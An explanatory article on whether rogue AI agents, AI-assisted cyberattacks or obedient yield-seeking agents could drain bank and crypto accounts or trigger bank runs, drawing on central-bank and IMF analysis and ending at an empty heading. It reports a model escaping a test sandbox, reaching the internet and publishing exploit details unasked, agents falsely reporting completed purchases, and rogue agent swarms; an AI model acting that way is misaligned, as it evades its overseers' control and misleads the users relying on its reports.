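# Rogue AI and the financial system: could AI empty bank accounts and crypto wallets or start a panic?

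## What the scenarios claim, and how bank deposits and crypto wallets work

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as logging in to a website or sending a payment, as well as producing text. On 22 October 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, revealed that large US banks were finding such agents inside their customers' accounts. On 23 October, *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (CBS News, 2026) brought the story to a wider public, and *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026) reported that the banks were also planning for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe.

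The AI agents in customers' accounts were generally there because the customers had handed over their own logins. The two Axios reports therefore do not together show that machines have broken into accounts and banks are preparing for the money to be taken. Mills distinguished this access from the summer's attack in which a swarm of AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, called it irresponsible to conflate "user-authorized agentic behavior and cyberattacks". He has a point, but more than two categories are needed.

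### Four scenarios

The public argument tends to run together at least four different events.

| Scenario | Who acts | Whose intention it breaks | What somebody loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rogue AI system takes money on its own | The AI system | Its developer's and its user's | Money, which may belong to people with no connection to the system |
| Criminals use AI to take money | People, with AI as their tool | The developer's and the victim's | The victim's money |
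| A user-authorised agent does something its user did not want | The agent, with access the customer gave it | The customer's | Usually one customer's money |
| Many agents do as they were told and together cause a run | Agents acting for many depositors | Nobody's | The bank's funding, and possibly the bank |

A **rogue AI system** is one that takes consequential actions that neither its developer nor its user wanted or allowed. The press uses "rogue" more loosely, and it can mean any bot that a bank did not authorize. Under the stricter meaning, the scenario requires a system to act against the wishes of everyone responsible for it, and also to reach an account or wallet and move the funds. Evidence that AI systems sometimes act against those wishes is not yet evidence that they also get into accounts or wallets and move funds.

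**Misuse** is harm that people do using an AI system, which may work exactly as they intend. It includes crimes of very different sizes. Axios' *AI's threat to your money* mentions both attacks on financial infrastructure and small, targeted frauds that drain a single account. A bank that is good at stopping one kind could be poor at stopping the other.

A **user-authorised agent** is an agent that a customer has given access to an account, whether or not the bank permits it. Most banks' guidelines require people to log in to their own accounts, so an agent that uses a customer's password usually breaks the bank's rules, even with the customer's consent. Most of the "unauthorized" agents in the October headlines were user-authorised in this sense.

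AI agents often fail in mundane ways. At a panel covered in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, the moderator, Chana Schoenberger, imagined an agent that reports buying a plane ticket when it has bought nothing. The customer finds out at the airport, and a dispute follows over who is at fault, even though nobody stole anything and the agent had no plans of its own. The brokerage Robinhood already offers accounts for agents that hold the money separately, with hard spending limits and a button that shuts the agent off, but it puts the risk on the user. A more cautious approach is read-only access, which lets an agent see account information but not move money, though the agent can still misreport a balance. Mills found that most banks had allowed read-only access or were heading that way.

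Mistaken agents are harder to distinguish from rogue ones than the table suggests. Taken literally, the definition of a rogue AI system would include an agent that empties an account by accident, since nobody wanted that either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), uses "misalignment" for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and "mistake" for cases where the system did not know that its outputs would lead to the harm. The paper acknowledges that it uses "know" in a very broad sense. By this test, an agent that misreads "pay the March invoice" and pays it twice has made a mistake. An agent that sends the money somewhere it knows the customer has ruled out is rogue, even though the customer gave it the password.

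A bank can rarely tell which of these has happened, because both can begin with a correct login. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to determine whether a user had authorised an agent or the agent had gone rogue and gained access to the account. Other sources described agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their instructions. An agent that misunderstood its user, or followed an instruction the bank never saw, could leave the same trail as one acting independently.

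The remaining scenario needs no misbehaviour. In a **bank run**, many depositors withdraw at once because each fears that the bank will be unable to pay later. In an **agent-driven bank run**, AI agents acting for the depositors move the money. Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* suggests that AI assistants may soon start moving households' money automatically from US checking accounts that pay 0.1% on average to accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5.0%. The households would earn more interest and the agents would be doing their job, but the banks would lose deposits they were counting on. "Run" is a slightly loose term for this, since the money moves in search of interest rather than out of fear, but a bank short of cash would still have to cover the withdrawals.

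Shah and colleagues sort cases by intention because the remedies differ. Their four areas of risk are misalignment, misuse, mistakes and structural risks, which closely match the four scenarios. Monitoring and restricted access can keep criminals away from a dangerous capability, and testing and staged release catch mistakes. None of these measures does much about structural risks, which arise from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, so that changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. An agent-driven run is a structural risk, and fraud filters would not catch it because they look for false payments and every payment in the run is genuine.

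According to the paper, its areas overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a criminal who tricks a customer's agent into paying him would involve both misuse and a user-authorised agent. Officials tend to list the dangers side by side for the same reason. In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, which Reuters reported in *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr named agents whose authority a bank cannot confirm, legitimate agents that speed up runs, attackers equipped with AI, and "even rogue AI agents". A listener could easily mistake these separate dangers for a single large one.

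### What a bank deposit is

How bad these scenarios would be depends on what there is to take. *Money in the modern economy*, a Bank of England introduction by McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014), describes a bank deposit as an IOU from a commercial bank to its customer. If a woman has £1,000 in her account, her bank owes her £1,000. The balance on her screen is the bank's record of that debt, not a count of cash she owns in a vault. Most money now takes this form. In Britain at the end of 2013, deposits made up 97% of the money the public held.

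Theft from an account is therefore a wrongful change to a record. Suppose a thief gets her £1,000 sent to an account at another bank. Her bank's ledger now shows that the bank owes her nothing, and the other bank's ledger shows that it owes the thief £1,000. The two banks then settle up, typically in reserves, which are the central bank's IOUs to commercial banks. Known companies keep both ledgers under laws that courts can enforce, so people can correct the record. If her bank accepts that she did not send the payment, it can restore the £1,000 to her account the same afternoon.

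If the thief has already withdrawn the money, that correction leaves her bank owing her £1,000 again, with no asset to match the debt. The bank bears the loss unless it can recover the money from someone else. Whether it has to refund her depends on the law and on how the payment came about. But a company can absorb the loss on her behalf, so she can keep her savings even after a successful theft.

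Bank deposits are also vulnerable to a loss of trust, even without any theft. McLeay and colleagues say that money is special because everyone trusts it, and that people are less likely to accept an IOU in exchange if they doubt the issuer will repay it. A depositor who doubts that her bank will honor its IOU has a reason to swap it for another issuer's, even if the bank's records are perfect.

### What a crypto wallet is

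A crypto holding is also an entry on a ledger. A bank keeps its own ledger, while bitcoin and most other crypto assets use a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers hold copies of. Those computers accept a transfer when it comes with proof that the sender has the right **private key**, a secret number that authorises transfers from a wallet.

A crypto wallet stores the private keys to crypto assets, not the assets themselves, according to *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator. Each private key is paired with a public key, which the bulletin compares to an email address because other people can use it to send assets to the wallet but cannot use it to authorise a payment out. The private key is more like a password, except that a bank can reset a forgotten or stolen password, while nobody can change or replace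 a private key once it exists. An owner who loses the private key loses the assets permanently unless she has kept the seed phrase, a sequence of words that many wallets generate as a backup.

Anyone who has the key to a crypto wallet can transfer the assets in it. King & Spalding's *SEC clarifies broker-dealer custody rules for crypto assets* explains that brokers who must prove that they alone control a client's assets can no longer be sure of this once a copy of the key exists. Copying a key leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing until the balance falls, and there is usually no company responsible for restoring it.

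An AI agent with a customer's bank password is breaking the bank's rules, and the bank can try to detect it and shut it out. If the customer instead gives an agent the private key to a wallet she holds herself, she breaks no rules, and no institution controls access to the wallet. The agent can then do anything with the assets that she could.

A crypto wallet's security depends largely on where its key is kept. A "hot" wallet is connected to the internet, which makes it convenient but exposes it to attack. A "cold" wallet keeps the key offline, on a USB drive or even a piece of paper. It is generally safer from attackers, though its owner can still lose or damage it.

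Many people use a **custodial wallet**, for which a company such as a crypto exchange holds the private keys. Like a bank depositor, the customer relies on a company to do what it promised, but she may not have the same protections. The SEC bulletin warns that customers may lose access to their assets if the custodian is hacked, shuts down or goes bankrupt. It advises them to ask whether the company has theft insurance, and whether it lends out their assets or pools them with those of other customers.

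### Theft, outage and panic

AI "taking down the banks" can refer to any of three harms, and a bank may suffer one without the others.

Theft moves money to someone with no right to it. The woman whose £1,000 went to a stranger has suffered a theft, and so has her bank if it refunds her. Everyone else's account is untouched, and the payment system has worked normally, including when it sent her money to the stranger.

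In an outage, payments stop. Her £1,000 is still hers and the record is correct, but her card fails at the supermarket and her rent does not go out. An hour of this is a nuisance, but after a week people with savings may be unable to buy food, and firms may be unable to pay their staff. The claims are all still there when the systems come back, so the harm depends mainly on how long the outage lasts.

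A loss of confidence can ruin a bank without any theft or outage. Depositors come to doubt that the bank can pay all of them, so they withdraw their money. A bank lends out much of what it takes in and cannot call those loans back quickly, so it can fail if enough depositors withdraw.

The banks' contingency plans reflect the difference. As Mills described them, they cover protecting accounts, keeping operations running and reassuring customers if a large attack hits. These are separate jobs, because refunding stolen money does not restart a payment system, and a bank whose computers work perfectly can still lose its depositors. One harm may lead to another. A large theft might frighten people who lost nothing, and worried depositors might take an outage as a sign that their bank has run out of money. But these are claims about how people behave, and each needs its own evidence.

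### When trouble spreads

**Systemic risk** is the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer do its basic work, such as carrying payments, keeping savings safe and lending. If a bakery's card reader breaks, only the bakery loses sales. If its bank stops paying out for two weeks, the bakery cannot pay the mill, the mill cannot pay its drivers, and the drivers miss their rent, even though neither the mill nor the drivers had an account at that bank. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, described the authorities' task as making sure that "the next technology surprise" does not become a test of financial stability. On this view, surprises will happen, and the priority is to limit how far their effects spread.

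They can spread through **correlated failure**, in which many institutions or agents fail together because they share software, a supplier or an AI model. Similarly, a family that buys a second phone for emergencies, on the same network as the first, loses service on both if the network fails. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported Barr's concern about traders who rely on a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data. If the models react to the same news in the same way, the traders will make the same decision, even though each may believe they decided independently. Reuters' coverage of his speech also mentioned this herd-like behaviour.

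Correlated failure and systemic risk often appear together, but either can occur alone. Ten thousand copies of the same assistant could all fail to book the same flight without affecting the banking system. One very large bank could endanger the whole system through bad lending that no other bank had copied. The worrying combination is a shared fault in something that many banks or depositors cannot quickly stop using.

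Losses on AI investments are a separate risk from AI attacks on the financial system, but some survey figures combine the two. In a Federal Reserve survey, 87% of contacts cited AI as a salient risk to the financial system, and their worries included cyberattacks, complex AI financing and a fall in share prices if AI earnings slow.

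## The view that an AI-enabled attack could shake the whole financial system

The most prominent people who hold this view are central bankers and finance officials. They worry that an attack on software shared by many banks could stop payments or destroy records at several banks at once, and that people would then lose trust even in banks the attack did not affect. Few of them talk about AI emptying accounts one by one.

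### The alarm of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most capable AI models of its time. Anthropic did not release it to the public because it could break into computer systems. In testing, the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to about 40 companies, including JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool.

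The following week, finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. They had expected to discuss the Middle East conflict and government debt, but The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reported that Mythos dominated the talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already called in the heads of several big Wall Street banks, along with Federal Reserve chair Jay Powell, to talk about the flaws the model had exposed. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". He also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks that could spread across borders.

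Many of the people warning of the danger could not check Anthropic's claims. A European bank executive said the matter was obviously serious if the claims were true, but that it was too early to know. Spain's central bank, Banco de España, was more skeptical. Its paper *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) pointed out that all the available information came from Anthropic, which might also be promoting itself in a competitive market.

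There is now much less reason for that doubt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network without human help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then showed similar abilities. By 9 July, Bailey (2026) had told the chair of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, that Mythos was "no longer the only model of its kind".

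### The IMF's argument, link by link

The IMF makes the fullest version of the argument in a blog post of 7 May, *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), and at greater length in a June paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026). The concern is that AI makes familiar attacks faster and more frequent, and lets attackers aim them at many more targets at once. The argument does not depend on AI inventing new kinds of attack.

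The argument starts with the claim that software flaws are becoming easier to find and exploit. Adrian and colleagues at the IMF report that the average time between the public disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack using it has shrunk markedly since 2018. A growing share of attacks now come on or before the day of disclosure, when few users can have installed a fix. They also cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that activity by attackers using AI rose 89% between 2024 and 2025, and that the average time an intruder needed to move from the first compromised machine to others on the network fell by 65%, to 29 minutes.

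These figures show that attackers are getting faster, but they are weaker evidence of why. The trend in the chart began years before any model like Mythos existed, so AI cannot explain all of it. Most of the intrusions CrowdStrike detected used no malicious software and moved through authorised routes, which suggests that many attackers relied more on stolen or misused access than on newly discovered flaws. The figures also cover the whole economy, not just banks.

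The next link is correlated failure, meaning that one flaw could disrupt many banks at once because they run the same operating systems, rent computing from the same few cloud companies and send payments over the same networks. Adrian and colleagues support this mostly by describing how the industry works, but they also cite two precedents: a 2023 fault in the Bank of England's system for settling large sterling payments, and a February 2025 outage in TARGET, the equivalent for euros. Both were technical failures, not attacks. They show that trouble at a shared facility can reach core markets, though neither caused a financial crisis. Adrian and colleagues also acknowledge that supervisors have few standard measures of how concentrated these dependencies are, so nobody knows exactly how much damage a flaw in a widely shared system could do.

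The IMF then reasons that if AI can find a flaw in shared software quickly, attackers could use it against many banks before the banks can install a fix. This is plausible, but neither publication gives an example of it happening to banks. The blog post describes two obstacles: few people have access to the most capable models, and specialised banking software is harder to target because its code is not public. According to the post, both obstacles are likely to erode quickly. Adrian and colleagues say AI can find flaws in old and specialised code that human attackers struggle to read, but elsewhere they count AI's weaker performance against custom-built systems as a mitigating factor.

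Simultaneous breaches would then have to cause a financial problem. Suppose that four large banks cannot send or receive payments on a Monday morning. Other banks waiting for those payments run short of cash. Lenders who normally renew their overnight loans to the four banks wait until they know more. The result is a funding strain, in which banks may own plenty of valuable assets but cannot raise cash that day.

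People could then doubt whether banks are solvent, meaning that their assets are worth more than their debts. Banks that need cash sell bonds in a hurry, which lowers the value of the same bonds held by healthy banks. People outside the banks cannot tell how much the attack has cost or whose records are accurate, so they may assume the worst. Adrian and colleagues add that markets might react faster than the authorities are used to. In a later blog post, *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) observed that AI is moving trading and lending decisions closer to real time.

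The IMF has little direct evidence for these last steps. It said in its 2024 report, as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024), that cyber incidents "thus far have not been systemic". A few studies have found that depositors withdraw money after attacks on individual banks, but that is much narrower than a loss of confidence in banks generally. Adrian and colleagues recommend that authorities run simulations to evaluate whether an operational shock could plausibly become systemic through lending and asset prices, so they treat the question as open.

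The whole sequence is less likely than any single step in it, because every step has to happen. But the later steps become more likely once the earlier ones have happened. An attack bad enough to stop several banks for a week would greatly raise the chance of a funding strain and doubts about solvency.

### How bad an attack would have to be

According to Banco de España, an attack would cause a systemic episode only if the damage were simultaneous, severe and prolonged, and hit either multiple banks or suppliers that much of the industry uses. The bank concludes that isolated incidents are unlikely to threaten financial stability, warns against alarmist interpretations, and finds no evidence of an immediate systemic threat from models such as Mythos.

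It also describes a slower danger that more dramatic accounts tend to miss. Repeated attacks could force banks to spend more on security every year, raise their borrowing costs, and bankrupt some companies that owe them money. Banks would then earn less and have less capital to absorb losses in an ordinary recession, even though no single attack had brought the system down.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, asks what would make the situation better or worse. Its answer depends on how much further AI's attacking abilities improve, how soon malicious people get hold of them, and how quickly firms learn to fix their systems. The report sketches three indicative scenarios:

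- In the best case, defenders use AI well enough to find and fix flaws before attackers can use them at scale. Firms still face constant repair work and come to depend on a handful of AI companies.
- In the middle case, the large banks defend themselves well, but a smaller supplier that many of them share is compromised or has to shut down, and several banks lose service together.
- In the worst case, attackers get the tools quickly and firms adapt slowly. Known but unfixed flaws pile up, similar attacks succeed at several firms, and disruption spreads through payments and trading while nobody can judge its scale.

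The Bank of England expects more frequent repairs in all three, and the repairs are themselves a risk. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, around 20 times its normal rate. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software but had reported only 1,596 of them to the people who maintain it. Banks need to test every fix before installing it, because a faulty one can crash the systems it was meant to protect. A rushed fix could therefore cause an outage without any attack.

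In one AISI test, GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to finish a task that takes a human expert around 12 hours. Recent models have also broken into simulated company networks, but nobody was defending those networks, and the Bank of England cautioned that such results do not show that AI can reliably and secretly attack a well-defended bank. It finalised that assessment in late June, before a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company. Hugging Face is not a bank, but the attack makes the difference between tests and real conditions less reassuring.

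Limited access may not provide much protection for long either. The Bank of England cites evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may lag the best closed models by only four to eight months. On that estimate, abilities like those Mythos had in April would become freely available between August and December 2026. Users can often easily remove the safeguards on open-weight models.

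### Bailey's warnings and the damage to records

In his July letter to the Treasury Committee, Bailey wrote that malicious actors could "in theory" use frontier AI to help them attack institutions, but that the models were expensive to run at scale and people seemed to have used them mainly to find and repair flaws. He did not expect these limits to last. He said the Bank of England's stress tests would probably need to give more weight to disruption that hits many firms at once.

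He was blunter in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, which the FSB published on 31 August. In it, he called cyber risk the "most immediate concern" that frontier AI posed to the financial system. According to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026), he told firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for "more severe scenarios" in which several firms, or the technology they share, fail at the same time. He also stressed that they should be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on wiped or new machines because nothing on the old ones can be trusted.

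That advice points to a worse kind of damage than theft, the loss of accurate records. A bank needs those records to reverse a theft, so an attacker who corrupted the ledger and its backups would take that remedy away. The UK government's National Risk Register for 2026, which Martin compares with Bailey's warning, describes a similar worst case in which an attack on financial infrastructure overwrites data on hard drives, recovery takes years, and people who no longer trust their balances withdraw their money in large numbers. This is the strongest form of the view because it explains how an attack could cause a panic without any theft.

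It is also a planning scenario that would be hard to carry out. An attacker would have to damage both the main records and the backups at an institution that many others rely on, before anyone could isolate a clean copy. When Bailey wrote, attackers had plenty of newly disclosed flaws to use, but Martin noted that nobody had yet observed widespread attacks using them.

Besides AI-enabled attacks, Bailey's letter described investors who had borrowed heavily to buy shares, high prices for AI companies and strained government bond markets. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), he feared that a large shock, or a combination of shocks, could set off several of these weaknesses at once. An attack that banks would survive in calm markets might do far more harm if share prices were already collapsing.

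The FSB's practical response has been slower and more ordinary. In May, City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos* reported that Anthropic would brief FSB members on the weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system. In June the FSB opened a consultation on twelve "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI, one of which covers cyber risk and draws on early lessons from frontier models. But the consultation is mainly about how banks should manage their own use of AI, and a bank could follow all twelve practices and still share a vulnerable supplier with its competitors.

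### Attackers with AI, or AI acting alone

Nearly all of these official warnings are about misuse. Banco de España's systemic scenario requires "misuse of these AI models", and the Bank of England's scenarios depend on how soon "malicious actors" gain access. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, in a May statement issued jointly with the Bank of England and the Treasury, said that frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, but it described the resulting threat as one that arises if people use these abilities maliciously.

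Rogue AI is a minor topic in the IMF paper. Adrian and colleagues recount how Mythos escaped a closed environment during a controlled security test, reached the internet, emailed a researcher and, without being asked, published details of how to exploit flaws. They also cite a 2024 FSB warning that misaligned AI could undermine financial stability without any malicious intent. But the policy lessons they draw from Mythos concern its abilities, the tests used to measure them and the need for stronger defences, and these lessons depend little on the escape.

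Press coverage is more mixed. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, an Axios report of 9 October, Curi (2026) writes that a catastrophe could come either from a swarm of rogue agents that escapes a company's internal tests or from a bad actor who finds an unexpected use for an available model. Her example of the damage one person can do is a clear case of misuse, in which a hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal data on tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. Stealing data is serious, but it is not the same as taking customers' money, and the theft did not stop the banks from operating.

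Part of the IMF's argument applies to any attacker. If a hundred banks run the same faulty software, they are exposed to a criminal and to a rogue AI system alike. But a thief needs payments to keep working long enough to move the money, so wiping a bank's records makes more sense for a hostile state, a saboteur or perhaps an extortionist. A rogue AI system would need its own reason to wipe them, and none of these official analyses gives one.

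Limiting the strongest models to trusted users keeps those models away from criminals, at least for a while. It does much less to protect against a rogue AI system, which could start out inside the company that built it or on a trusted user's systems. Someone mainly worried about rogue AI therefore has less reason than the Bank of England to find restricted access reassuring.

### What the preparations reveal

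Some people who hold this view have begun planning for such an attack. Curi reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told her they expected a major event within six to twelve months. Two weeks later, Mills reported that large US banks were making their own plans. Several of them had tested Mythos early, and she reported that they were planning for the worst more out of concern about frontier models than about the agents in customers' accounts.

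Mills herself acknowledges that critical industries are required to plan for disasters, and that a bank that refused would be guilty of malpractice. The existence of bank plans is therefore almost no evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Banks were also worried about cyberattacks before Mythos. In a Bank of England survey from the first half of 2026, carried out before the latest models were announced, 82% of respondents named cyberattack among the top five risks to the UK financial system.

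The objection is weaker against the AI companies, since Mills describes a duty on critical infrastructure providers. But the AI companies' planning has a different purpose from the banks'. Curi describes them preparing for public anger and political backlash, mainly by racing to educate members of Congress who might write laws in a hurry after a disaster. A company that could lose a lot from a new law would want a plan even if it thought the disaster unlikely. OpenAI told her that its scenarios "are not treated as inevitable", and Anthropic declined to comment.

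The insiders' forecast has a deadline of October 2027, so it can be checked, but it is weak evidence about banks. Curi does not name the insiders, and their "major event" need not involve the financial system. They may also know what an AI model can do without knowing how quickly a bank can restore its records.

A few people are preparing at home. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI research company Elicit, posted a checklist on X for attacks that take out financial systems, power grids or the internet. *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his advice to "get a few weeks of spending in cash". The list also includes a satellite internet terminal, a battery with solar panels, water, food and a hand-cranked radio. These are precautions against an outage. A few weeks of cash would buy groceries while cards were down, but it wouldn't replace stolen savings. Keeping cash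 at home costs very little, so it can be sensible even for someone who thinks such an attack quite unlikely.

Changes in what the authorities ask for are better evidence of official concern than the existence of plans. Routine planning did not require Bessent to call in the bank chiefs, or Bailey to ask for more severe scenarios than firms had been preparing for. These steps show that well-informed officials became more worried during 2026, though not that they think a systemic attack is likely. Bailey wrote in his July letter that the Bank of England is considering whether critical banking services need a "stand-in facility", a more expensive measure that would provide a minimum level of service from a separate system if the main one were destroyed.

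## The view that obedient agents could start a bank run

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI could hurt banks even if nobody attacks them and every agent does what its owner asked. He published the argument on 27 September 2026, the same month Meta released Muse, an AI assistant that can act for its users. Muse quickly reached the top of the app charts.

### Slok's argument about cheap deposits

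A household that keeps $10,000 in a typical US checking account earns about $10 a year in interest. At SoFi, one of the financial technology companies Slok mentions, it would earn 4.5%, or $450. Many people still leave their money where it is because opening a new account is a chore and the lost interest is easy to ignore, and this gives banks cheap money to lend.

Slok's note for Apollo describes agents that would do the chore automatically. If every household used one, he wrote, banks "could lose a large share of the cheap deposits" that fund their loans (quoted in Beliūnas, 2026, *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking's cheapest money*). Advice alone would not have this effect. According to a report by Bank of America analyst Ebrahim Poonawala, covered by the Chinese news site 金融界 in *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了？* (2026), a chatbot can only tell customers that they are earning too little, whereas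 an agent can find the idle cash, compare rates and move the money.

Investors were uneasy even before Slok wrote. The week before, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo shares each fell about 3% in a single day. Beliūnas reports that a Goldman Sachs basket of companies that benefit from consumer inertia lost more than 7% in six trading sessions. But investors seem to have been worried about profits. A bank that has to pay its depositors more will earn less, and a 3% fall in its shares is a plausible response. Investors who expected a bank run would probably have sold much more.

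### Barr's warning about speed

Seven weeks later, Barr (2026) gave the idea official backing in Milan in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, his fourth speech in a year devoted entirely to AI. According to EconoTimes, he said an agent could move a deposit automatically if it found a better rate elsewhere or a sign of financial strain.

Slok's argument relies only on the first trigger, a gap in rates. Such a gap can last for months, and a bank can close it by paying depositors more. The second trigger, a sign of strain at the bank, is a reason to withdraw money immediately, and suddenly offering a high rate may only make the bank look more desperate.

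Barr worried that agents would leave banks and regulators less time to respond. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), a Hong Kong news report on the speech, described runs compressed into minutes. A bank that needs cash has to sell assets or borrow against them, and buyers and lenders need time to check those assets.

The same report lists the protections Barr wanted: proof that the customer explicitly agreed to the particular action, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values. Requiring proof of consent would probably slow transfers to accounts with better rates, because many customers would ignore the request for approval. It would do less to slow withdrawals in a panic, because frightened customers would approve them at once.

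Barr's worry about traders who rely on similar AI models also applies to bank runs, because a bank facing a run will get less for its assets if those traders are selling the same ones that day. But he said generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

### Why sensible depositors run

The standard economic explanation of bank runs does not require an attacker or irrational depositors. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published it in 1983 and later shared a Nobel prize for their work on banks.

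In their model, depositors want to be able to withdraw at any time, but the bank's borrowers need the money for years. The bank can satisfy both because only a few depositors need cash on any given day. The others are better off waiting as long as most people wait. If many withdraw, the bank has to sell its loans early at a loss, and it pays people in the order they arrive until the money runs out. So a depositor who expects a rush is better off trying to withdraw first.

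This means the same bank can have two stable outcomes. Each depositor does best by doing what she expects the others to do, so the bank survives if everyone expects the others to stay and fails if everyone expects them to leave. Economists call each outcome an equilibrium because nobody can do better by changing only her own decision.

Suppose 100 people have each deposited $1 in a bank. The bank keeps $10 in cash and lends out $90, and after a year the borrowers will repay $99 with interest. The bank is sound, because by then it will have $109 to cover its $100 of deposits. But if it has to sell the loans in a hurry, buyers will pay only 70 cents for each dollar lent, or $63 in total, so the bank can pay out at most $73 today.

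The table shows what happens to the depositors who wait, assuming that they share whatever remains at the end of the year.

| Depositors who leave today | Loans the bank has to sell | What each remaining depositor gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | $1.09 |
| 10 | None | $1.10 |
| 25 | $21.43 | $1.01 |
| 26 | $22.86 | Just under $1.00 |
| 50 | $57.14 | $0.72 |
| 73 | $90.00 | Nothing |

The bank cannot pay everyone if more than 73 people ask for their money, but a depositor can have reason to withdraw when far fewer do. She does slightly better by waiting if she expects 25 others to withdraw, but better by taking her dollar now if she expects 26. Anything that convinces her that 26 will withdraw, including a false rumour, gives her reason to do the same.

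The bank is more vulnerable if traders behave as Barr fears. If their heavy selling elsewhere pushes the price of the loans down to 60 cents, the bank can pay out only $64, and the tipping point falls from 26 withdrawals to 21.

The model does not explain which of the two outcomes will happen. That depends on what depositors expect of each other, and agents could change those expectations in either direction. An agent that understood the bank's finances might ignore a baseless rumour that would frighten its owner. It might also work out that other agents were about to withdraw their owners' money, and withdraw first.

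### When many depositors rely on one model

Suppose each of the 100 depositors has a 5% chance of withdrawing on a given day for her own reasons, such as a car repair or a holiday. On average, five will withdraw. The chance that more than 73 will withdraw is about 1 in 10^73, and the chance of reaching the tipping point of 26 is about 1 in 370 billion.

Now suppose that all 100 customers follow one AI model, which has a 5% chance of telling them to withdraw on a given day and gives everyone the same answer. The average is still five withdrawals a day, but there is now a 5% chance each day that everyone withdraws at once, causing a run. A single depositor behaves the same way in both cases, so a developer could test an agent thoroughly on its own and miss the problem.

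Using several models protects this bank only if no single model has enough users to start a run. Suppose half the depositors use one model and half use another, and each model independently produces "withdraw" on 5% of days. Both do so on only one day in 400, but at least one does so on almost 10% of days. On those days at least 50 people leave, well past the tipping point. If the other half then react, the bank fails, so runs are about twice as common as with one model. With four equally popular models, each accounts for 25 depositors, a loss that the bank can just survive. A run would then require two or more models to produce "withdraw" on the same day, which has a probability of about 1.4%.

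These examples are deliberately extreme. Human depositors are not independent, since they read the same news and talk to each other, and they started bank runs for centuries before AI existed. Agents built on one model would not always act alike either, because their customers' needs and instructions differ. One customer may have rent due on Friday, and another may have told her agent never to move her savings. Nobody has measured at a real bank whether agents would withdraw money together more than people do.

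In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply the point about shared models to any harm that a group of agents might do, of which a bank run is one possible example. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but wrote in their own names, and the paper is preliminary.

As their main result, Nagaraj and Lee prove that a shared model sets a minimum for expected shortfall, and that adding more agents never lowers this minimum. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, for example on the worst 5% of days. Among 100 independent depositors in the example above, about 10% leave on those days. Among 10,000, about 5.5% leave, because individual decisions increasingly cancel out. This is why a large bank can normally predict its withdrawals well. But if all the depositors follow one model, everyone leaves on the worst 5% of days, whether there are 100 of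 them or 10,000.

When the agents can also react to one another, the total harm grows as each agent defers more to its peers. If agents defer more under stress, they can start moving together even when no shared fault set them off. This resembles the bank run Diamond and Dybvig described, in which a depositor withdraws her money because she thinks others will.

Nagaraj and Lee advise limiting dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring cannot remove the floor. The paper assumes that nobody can intercept or undo the agents' actions, and its conclusion is strongest where that is true. Bank payments only partly fit this assumption. A bank can delay a payment before it leaves, although customers who cannot get at their money may become even more frightened. The paper's numbers are only illustrative. Its mathematics shows that a shared model can create a danger that ordinary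 diversification does not remove, but not how large that danger is today. Nagaraj and Lee call fitting their mathematical model to real data the central open problem.

### Seven language models in a simulated bank run

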